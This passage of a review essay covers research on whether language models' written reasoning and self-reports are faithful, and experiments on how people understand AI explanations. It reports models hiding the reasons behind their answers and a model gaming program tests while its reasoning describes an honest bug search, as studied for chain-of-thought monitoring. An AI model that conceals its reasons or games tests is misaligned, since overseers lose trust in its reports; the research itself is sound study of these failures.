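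The paper is inconsistent about whether the follow-up question went to every model that had received a planted reason or only to those that had left the item out. If it went to all of them, some models had to explain an omission they hadn't made, and the disclosure rates are too low. In that case, DeepSeek-R1 might have disclosed up to 63% of the plausible reasons it followed. Its rate for extreme reasons would still be no more than 7%, so the main finding would still hold.

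Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons about four times as often as extreme ones, even though both kinds had appeared in the same place in its reasoning. Sarkar's explanation, that models have no access to what produced their answers, cannot account for this difference. A more likely explanation is that training has taught the model which reasons are appropriate to give a user.

Hao and colleagues go further and describe the replies as concealment. In Qwen3-8B, they found that internal activity during the false explanations overlapped with patterns associated with sycophancy and dishonesty. The correlations they report, 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.41 for dishonesty, are the highest for any single item and are weak evidence for anything like an intention to deceive.

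The test did not include closed models because outsiders have no access to those models' reasoning text. A customer or regulator who wanted to repeat the test on a commercial model would face the same obstacle.

### Which steps matter

Even a complete chain of thought may not show the reader which parts of it counted. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by restarting the model from that point. If 26 out of 50 restarts before a step end in the model's original answer, and 47 out of 50 do so after it, the step has raised the chance of that answer from 52% to 94%. They call the difference the step's advantage:

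A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after the model adds step a.

At one step in a competition geometry problem, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The model had written that its error might lie in the coordinates of point A, and this led it to a wrong sign. Earlier it had written that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again. The two remarks look equally important, but the earlier one had not changed the chance.

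In one set of solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these important steps from the text, and even the best fell far short of the highest score the measurements allowed. The researchers then trained models for this task. Of the 0.5% of steps that the more capable trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the solution was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. Important steps may be easier to find in wrong solutions because the model solving the problem often makes up its answer in the last step, and a trained model can learn to pick out that step.

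Adding a cue to the prompt also made the reasoning matter less. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which most readers thought the narrator had behaved badly. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one important step. With a cue suggesting that the narrator was not to blame, 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. A response could therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the cue, even though none of its written steps had changed the outcome.

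But a step with no advantage may still be needed. If a model always works out a logical expression correctly, every restart gives the same answer and no step changes the odds, but the model may still need to write the steps down. Du and colleagues make this point, but overlook it when they say that larger models, and models in "thinking" mode, have effectively solved more problems before they begin to write. Their measurements show that these models are more likely to reach the right answer when they start from the beginning. Each restart includes the reasoning that the model then writes, so the measurements cannot show that it would have reached that answer without writing.

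### When a model needs its written reasoning

Hao and colleagues' experiment is evidence that written reasoning can change a model's answers. When they planted one sentence in the chain of thought telling the model to leave out an expected item, the share of answers containing that item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points. If the model had settled on its list in advance and written its reasoning only for show, it would have kept Einstein. A planted instruction is cruder than an ordinary step in an argument, but in the geometry example an ordinary step also had a large effect.

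The effect also seems to depend on difficulty. Du and colleagues found that responses to easy school mathematics contained fewer important steps, while responses to problems from the American competition AIME almost always contained at least one. They cite 2025 work by Scott Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. This makes sense if the text serves as working memory. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to write down the real intermediate results to get the right answer, but someone who already knows the answer can write down any steps.

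This is encouraging for anyone who wants to catch a model doing something complicated and harmful. Young mentions an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even if it does not mirror the computation exactly. It is less encouraging for the woman at the bank, because a language model can turn down an application with three figures on it without written working, and its stated reasoning is least likely to be faithful in such cases.

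Developers may be able to make a model depend more on its reasoning. Jia and colleagues tried several ways to do this during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. One method stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the weights are being adjusted, so the model learns to pass the information through its chain of thought. They tested the methods on arithmetic with hints and on repairing faulty programs, where a model can cheat by storing the expected test results while its reasoning describes an honest search for the bug. The methods made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow a wrong hint. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

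### Training models to describe themselves

Training can change what a language model is able to report about itself, although Sarkar's title says that language models cannot explain themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint attached and asked whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. They found the correct reply by running the model again without the hint. The model's replies were entirely correct 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% of the time after training on examples of correct replies.

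Li and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B had any advantage in describing itself by giving a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same training to describe Qwen3-8B. Llama reached 58.1%. They got a similar result when they altered Qwen3-8B's internal activity and asked what effect this would have. After training, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B without training.

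The advantage may come from similarity between models rather than from a model's special access to its own workings. In another task, models had to describe what activated particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, which scored 76.2. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, though it improved to 74.1 after the researchers aligned its internal activity with that of Llama-3.1-8B.

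Li and colleagues also acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because training changes the model, but the replies counted as correct describe the model as it was before training. A bank that trained its lending model this way might get accurate explanations of how the model used to make decisions, rather than how it makes them now.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour and penalised it for changing that behaviour. Its behaviour still shifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% in moral judgments of people's stories, and 63% in decisions about whether to refuse a request. No training example had described the new behaviour. Without the penalty, the behaviour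 shifted further, and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

Trained explanations add little when a bank can rerun the model with a lower debt figure. They are more useful when reruns are slow or the question is about the model's internal workings. Even then, Li and colleagues say people should check them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Whether a report comes from what it describes

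A report can be accurate by coincidence, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people's reports of their own reasons sometimes are. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore count a model's self-report as introspection only if it is both faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning that the process it describes caused the report.

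Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and three other attributes. They gave each character random weights for the attributes and showed the model only which options the character preferred. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model could not work out the answer from common sense about washing machines.

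The model learned to make the intended choices before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became as accurate.

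To test for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in whether their reports were accurate. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. They also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the effect.

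Guo and colleagues looked for a shared cause in a different way. They copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured how far this shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89 in the model whose explanations followed its current behaviour and 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty.

These tests compare groups of models and cannot yet show whether an individual report is trustworthy. The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but not based on the process they describe. Their task also used a weighted sum of five attributes, like the bank's old scorecard, and few decisions that people want language models to explain are that simple.

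Ordinary models do much worse when the question concerns their internal activity. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight open-weight models during some runs but not others, and asked each model whether anything had changed. Someone using the models' replies to tell an altered run from an unaltered one would have been right 50.07% of the time, no better than chance.

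Information about the alterations was available to report in the internal activity of two of the models, from which a simple statistical classifier distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained for this task classified all 200 test runs correctly. One of the untrained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but tended to express less confidence in it after an alteration.

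Ferrara contrasts these results with experiments that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published in 2025. Lindsey inserted a concept into a large model's internal activity, and the model sometimes reported that something was unusual and occasionally named the concept. Production models gave no false positives in 100 runs with nothing inserted. Size may explain part of the difference, since the largest model Ferrara tested had 15 billion parameters. Ferrara has released the test as software that others can run on larger models.

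## Experiments comparing the feeling of understanding with tested understanding

Researchers check a language model's account of itself against what the model does. A person's claim to understand a model needs a similar check, and psychologists had developed tests of understanding long before anyone tried to explain an algorithm.

### Empty reasons at a photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) introduced the idea of placebic information. In its best-known experiment, an experimenter walked up to people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Sometimes she gave no reason, sometimes she said she was in a rush, and sometimes she said it was because she had to make copies, which is true of everyone who wants to use a copier.

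When she asked a small favour, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. For a large favour, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The empty reason therefore raised agreement only when the favour was small. Each of the small-favour groups had 15 or 16 people, so the gap between no reason and the empty one was only five people.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes four follow-up studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed to the request when the reason given was within the experimenter's control than when it was not, so they must have taken in some of what they heard.

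A refused loan matters much more than a wait for a copier, so if the copier results carry over, an applicant who reads that she "did not meet our criteria" should notice that the sentence explains nothing. But the experiments measured only whether people complied, and they didn't give people anything to understand.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each device works, answered a question that required this knowledge, and read an expert's description, rating their understanding again along the way. Their ratings fell. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the names of capitals, procedures such as baking, and film plots, so people were not simply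 overconfident about everything. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes several reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. One is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to think they know how it works. Another is that people have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they don't notice gaps in their understanding as readily as they notice that they can't name a country's capital. A feature attribution seems likely to encourage the first mistake, because it is a list of named parts.

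### Ratings that fell after the test results

Chromik and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model in place of the zip. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Participants could view more requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

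Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the model's inputs, and 7 meant that they thought they also knew the effect of particular values and how these might interact. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 online workers did so alone.

| Mean rating | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
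| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online workers rated their understanding above 4 even without an explanation. The explanations raised their ratings further, but their test scores did not support those ratings. Most of the test's eight questions involved predicting the model's estimate for a new borrower. Guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers on average. The moderated group got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66.

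Taking the test did not lower average ratings. Most of people's predictions were wrong, but they felt as confident as before until they saw the correct answers. Writing an explanation lowered ratings in the moderated group, where people spent about 11 minutes on it, but made no significant difference online, where they spent under 7 minutes.

People seldom see such results outside an experiment. The woman's brother took her advice not to apply for a loan, so she never found out that she had misjudged the bank's model.

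The final ratings are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Online workers tended to lower their ratings even when they got five of the eight questions right, so some may have been reacting to a disappointing score. Because Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without seeing the explanations, their experiment shows that people overrated what they had learned, but not whether the explanations taught them anything.

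### Placebic explanations from machines

Malin Eiband and colleagues applied Langer's comparison to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people in a laboratory used a prototype that recommended food and gave a real explanation, a placebic one or none. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it measured trust rather than understanding.

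Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment that also tested what people had learned. They divided 189 people into three equal groups and asked them to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing a Social Security pension. For each case, participants saw the person's marital status, current age, lifespan and basic pension, chose an age with a slider, and then saw the right answer.

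During ten practice problems, all three groups saw the right answers. One group also read informative explanations, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another read placebic explanations, for instance that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group read no explanations. Everyone then did ten more problems without help, for a cash bonus based on accuracy.

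| Mean error in years | Informative | Placebic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.23 |
| Test | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |

The informative group did significantly better on the test than the placebic group, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction surveys cannot replace performance tests.

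However, the informative group's advantage over the group with no explanations was about a third of a year and not statistically significant (p = .07). The informative group earned significantly higher bonuses than both other groups, but the bonus did not distinguish between errors of four years and errors of eight. On the main measure, the experiment therefore shows that informative explanations are better than empty ones, but does not quite show that they are better than none.

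The empty explanations did not please people more than no explanations did, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to. All three groups answered satisfaction questions only about the practice session, and their answers did not differ significantly. The group without explanations did not rate the agent because it had received no messages from one.

Satisfaction with the agent is also a poor measure of felt understanding, since two of its three questions asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. A separate set of questions asked whether the explanations had helped them understand. The informative group gave somewhat higher ratings on these, but the data were inconclusive about whether the groups differed. People who rated the explanations as more helpful also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent had almost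 no relation to error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that liking an explainer is a poor guide to what one has learned from it, but much weaker evidence that the feeling of understanding is worthless.

Shymanski and colleagues review other studies of placebic explanations, and the results are mixed. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave a placebic explanation than when it gave none. But Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw meaningless heatmaps differed in confidence from those who saw meaningful ones. Empty explanations may be easier to detect in images, because people can see that the highlighted patch is unrelated to the object.

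### How correct an explanation has to be

Placebic explanations contain no useful information. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested explanations that were partly wrong. The researchers showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The graphs rose and fell at random, but the researchers had added a peak to those in Class A and a valley to those in Class B. Coloured highlighting marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used, but people still had to work out that this stretch rose in one class and dipped in the other.

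The highlighting overlapped the correct stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Mean accuracy | Stated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
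| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were clearly less accurate when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already close to guessing. With fully correct highlighting, some people predicted very well and others hardly better than chance. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above .75.

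The feeling of understanding fell much less than tested understanding. When the highlighting was fully correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% when the highlighting was 70% correct and 37% when it was 55% correct, although only two people in that last group could say what the AI was looking for.

The ratings were also least informative for people with bad explanations, who most needed a warning. Among people shown fully correct highlighting, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between .28 and .43 depending on the question. In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero.

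The two tests of understanding sometimes disagreed. With fully correct highlighting, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Of these, 12 stated the rule, nine gave a wrong one, and two gave none. The 11 who did not state it may have learned to respond to a shape they could not put into words, or had a wrong theory that happened to work. At 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who stated the rule got fewer than 16 predictions right. Some may have known what to look for but been misled by highlighting that was slightly out of place, though Baer and colleagues also point out that they counted a brief mention of "peaks" as a correct answer.

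Every group in the experiment saw some highlighting, so the experiment did not test whether a partly wrong explanation is worse than none. The results cast doubt on the assumption that any improvement in faithfulness will help users. Raising a method's faithfulness from 55% to 70% may make no difference to the people who read its explanations, and more than half of the participants who saw perfect highlighting still could not predict well.

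### Readers who fill the gaps

People have to understand an explanation before they can use it to understand a model. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this in *Explanation Navigator*, using a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people about three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed the same. The interviewer asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a certain score. None of the three explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions.

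The participants rarely said that an answer was missing and instead made assumptions to work one out. One saw that three inputs had counted against the applicant and concluded that "we need to increase them", which does not follow from SHAP values. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which inputs had mattered most, and seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important. Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably help, because some participants took any agreement between the explanations as proof that they had been right.

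Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each answered ten questions about either SHAP values or curves. The explanation did not contain the answer to six of them, and every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only the explanation recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about SHAP values and 16.4% of those about curves. They did much better on questions the explanation answered, with 67.6% correct for SHAP values.

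Other participants first practised with a chatbot that told them when their question went beyond the explanation and showed them an explanation that could answer it. They later took the test without the chatbot and recognised 65.7% and 60.6% of the unanswerable questions. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything. But they did not rate the explanation as significantly easier to understand than the untrained group did, even though the untrained group had misread most of its limits.

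This was a test of performance, but it tested understanding of an explanation rather than of a model.

### Better estimates and better feelings

Two other studies from 2026 report improved understanding, and what each result means depends on how the researchers measured it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals that give ranges instead of single values. For example, the bank might tell the woman that she would have got the loan with debt payments between 30% and 35% of her income. The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help and received SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals, ranges or no explanation.

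In the first part, people saw the AI's price and guessed the true one. Those shown ranges guessed significantly closer than those shown no explanation, and Röber and colleagues interpret this as better understanding of the model. But participants could have improved their guesses by moving them towards the AI's price, without knowing how the AI had arrived at it.

The second part was a forward simulation, the more direct of the study's two tests of understanding. People saw new houses without the AI's price or an explanation, and had to say what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than any other, so the study found no benefit from the ranges on this test.

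Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked people whether they understood the models but did not test them. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write plain-English explanations of seven technical charts, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. 128 people rated each chart with and without the text. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose felt understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust.

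Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding, and two details of the study make this hard to rule out. Felt understanding rose most for the circuit boards, by about half a point. The text for that chart mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but does not explain how the model works. The added text also had six parts, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants may have skimmed it.

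The explanations in Chromik's experiment also raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but the gain disappeared when people saw how badly they had predicted. The gain from the language model's text might remain after such a test, since readers may really have learned what the colours in a chart mean, but nobody has tested them yet.

### Feeling that one understands a human decision-maker

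People also overestimate how well they understand each other. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found that participants thought they understood a doctor's method of identifying skin cancer better than an algorithm's. When they had to explain the process, their ratings of their own understanding fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm. Tests of their knowledge found no corresponding advantage for the doctor. Participants were more reluctant to use a provider they thought they did not understand, and brief explanations that increased their felt understanding of the algorithm made them more willing to use it.

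In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johanna Melzner found that people had a stronger illusion of understanding human decisions than algorithmic ones. The researchers suggest that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. People do this less with an algorithm, so it seems more mysterious even when they know equally little about both.

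This may help explain two results on placebic explanations that Shymanski and colleagues cite. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought a human had made the decision, but not when they thought a machine had. Lee and colleagues found that empty explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. A reader who already believes she knows how people decide may supply the missing reasons herself when a person gives an empty explanation.

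The evidence gives some support to the complaint that people hold machines to a double standard, since part of their comfort with human decision-makers rests on an illusion of understanding. Removing that illusion would make people less sure that they understand their doctor, but it would not teach them anything about the algorithm.

### What short online experiments can show

An advantage of the artificial tasks in these studies is that the researchers know the right answer. Baer and colleagues made up the AI's rule themselves, so they could tell exactly who had misunderstood the AI. They also assigned people to groups at random, so differences between the groups are probably due to the highlighting. These experiments establish that people can feel they understand a model when they don't, so researchers who want to know whether people understand have to test them.

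The percentages are much less likely to carry over to other settings. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless graphs so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A loan officer has a lot of prior knowledge, which might help her notice that an explanation is absurd. It might also lead her to fill the explanation's gaps with plausible assumptions, as Xuan's participants did while knowing much less.

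Online participants also have little reason to try hard. Röber and colleagues paid £1.50 for a session of 16 to 30 minutes, plus a chance to win a £50 gift card. In Truss and colleagues' study, 53 of the 128 participants failed at least one attention check, although the results were similar without them. An applicant who has just been refused a mortgage would presumably read more carefully. But Chromik's results suggest that care helps only a little. The moderated group spent about ten minutes exploring the explanations and the online group about four, yet their test scores differed by only a fifth of a question.

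Experience with a model might help more than being careful. In Baer's experiment, the group with fully correct highlighting was already doing better than chance after seven practice predictions with feedback. Someone who works with a model every day sees thousands of its outputs, and may learn to predict it well whatever the explanations are like, or may get used to it and stop checking. A half-hour session cannot show which happens.

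These experiments also measure acceptance only indirectly. A refused applicant who is not satisfied with an explanation can phone the bank, ask a friend, complain or apply elsewhere. Participants in most of these studies had none of these options. They could rate an explanation as clear or unclear, but the next question appeared either way.

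## Experiments on how explanations change the decisions people make

In other experiments, participants see a case and a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and then give a final answer. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept correct advice, reject correct advice, and follow wrong advice. Some experiments also ask for an answer before the advice appears, to see who changes their mind.

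### Why more acceptance can mean better or worse decisions

Suppose a loan officer reads the files of 100 past borrowers and says which of them repaid. A model advises the officer, and its advice is right for 80 borrowers and wrong for 20. The table gives invented results for the officer with no explanation and with two kinds of explanation.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
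| Correct advice accepted | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| Correct advice rejected | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| All advice accepted | 68 | 80 | 80 |
| Right decisions | 72 | 80 | 64 |

With either explanation, she accepts 80 pieces of advice instead of 68. She makes eight more right decisions with A than without an explanation, and eight fewer with B. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Her overreliance is 40% without an explanation, 50% with A and 90% with B.

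When there are only two possible answers, her accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o),

where p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of correct advice she accepts and o is her overreliance. If an explanation raises a and o by the same amount d, her accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1). With a model that is right 80% of the time, an explanation that makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, good or bad, improves her accuracy by 6 points. So better decisions are not evidence that an explanation helped anyone tell good advice from bad. In the extreme case the advice is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the study used only correct advice, so overreliance could not occur.

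This measure of overreliance can also count sensible decisions as mistakes. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman objects in a blog post that researchers call it overreliance when someone follows a model after rightly judging that it is more likely to be correct than they are, and the model turns out to be wrong. If the loan officer cannot tell which advice is wrong, she does best by always following it, but she would then score 100% for overreliance. Comparing people who see the same advice with and without an explanation removes some of this problem, but it still does not show whether those who followed bad advice misjudged the model or relied on it reasonably.

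### When the model is no better than the person

Another weakness of explanation A is that it brings the officer to 80 right decisions, no more than the bank could have had by following the model without her. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that people with help did no better than the model alone in all eight earlier results they reviewed. In one of these, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

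Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Every group with AI help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words that either LIME or one of the researchers had picked. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones, so the arguments had no connection with how the model had reached its answer.

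People alone judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly, and the model alone judged 84% correctly. When people saw the model's answer and confidence, they judged 89% correctly. When they also saw highlighted words, they judged 88% correctly. None of the explanations in any of the three tasks significantly improved on showing just the model's answer and confidence.

For beer reviews and logic questions, the average change was small because explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on books for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

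They also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because someone who doubts the advice still has to find the right answer. For beer reviews, 70% of participants still found the AI useful when it gave these two-sided explanations with words chosen by a researcher, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

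Explanations may also make no difference. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of strangers from photographs. People were wrong by 10.0 years on average without help and by 8.4 years when they saw a model's guess. The error was 8.0 years when they also saw a faithful saliency map and 8.7 years when they saw a map that highlighted random areas of the background, but the differences between the maps were not significant. People stayed about as close to the model's guess whichever map they saw. They rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, against 5.37 for the faithful ones. One participant noticed that the AI had located the face poorly, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right.

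Experts may gain just as little from explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The second increase was not significant.

### Bad models with good-looking explanations

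In some experiments, the decision is whether to use a model at all. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from a set of rules that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail time and missed court dates.

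They showed 41 of the students either these rules or one of three explanations of them, and asked whether the students trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

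All three explanations agreed with the model in at least 97% of cases. The two that left out race could still do so because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. An auditor who relied on agreement alone would have approved the most misleading explanation.

Each group had only about ten people, and students may be easier to fool than judges. But a gap this large is unlikely to be chance, and the students also gave race and gender as their main reason in their comments. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students query the model through an interactive tool, which could show how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. These students had no more legal knowledge than the others, but they could ask about what worried them.

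The explanations in that study concealed the flaw, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when an explanation shows it. They gave clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' usual accuracy. 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations, and 231 saw predictions alone (MDedge).

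Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. The 4.4-point gain reflects predictions and explanations together, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed.

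University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To avoid the model's error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model should not be using it, and then make the diagnosis without the model. The explanation helped only with the first step, and only if she looked closely.

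A much smaller study suggests that explanations in doctors' own terms may not solve the problem. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, gave six radiologists 36 images of lung nodules. The model's explanations scored features that radiologists use themselves, such as how sharp a nodule's edge is, and sometimes showed similar examples. The radiologists did best with the fullest explanations when the model was right, but they also did worst with them when it was wrong. Six people are too few to settle the matter, and they saw only one flat image of each nodule instead of the three-dimensional scan they would normally have.

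### People who noticed that an explanation was nonsense

Some people object to bad explanations. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. To explain its labels, it highlighted the four most influential words for some groups and four random words for others. The remaining groups saw no highlighting.

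For the classifier that was right 76% of the time, average trust was 2.6 out of 5 with faithful highlighting or no highlighting, and 2.2 when random words were highlighted. This conflicts with the idea, encouraged by early work on placebic explanations, that one explanation works as well as another. For the most accurate classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered trust from 3.0 to 2.7. Nobody trusted the classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever its explanations.

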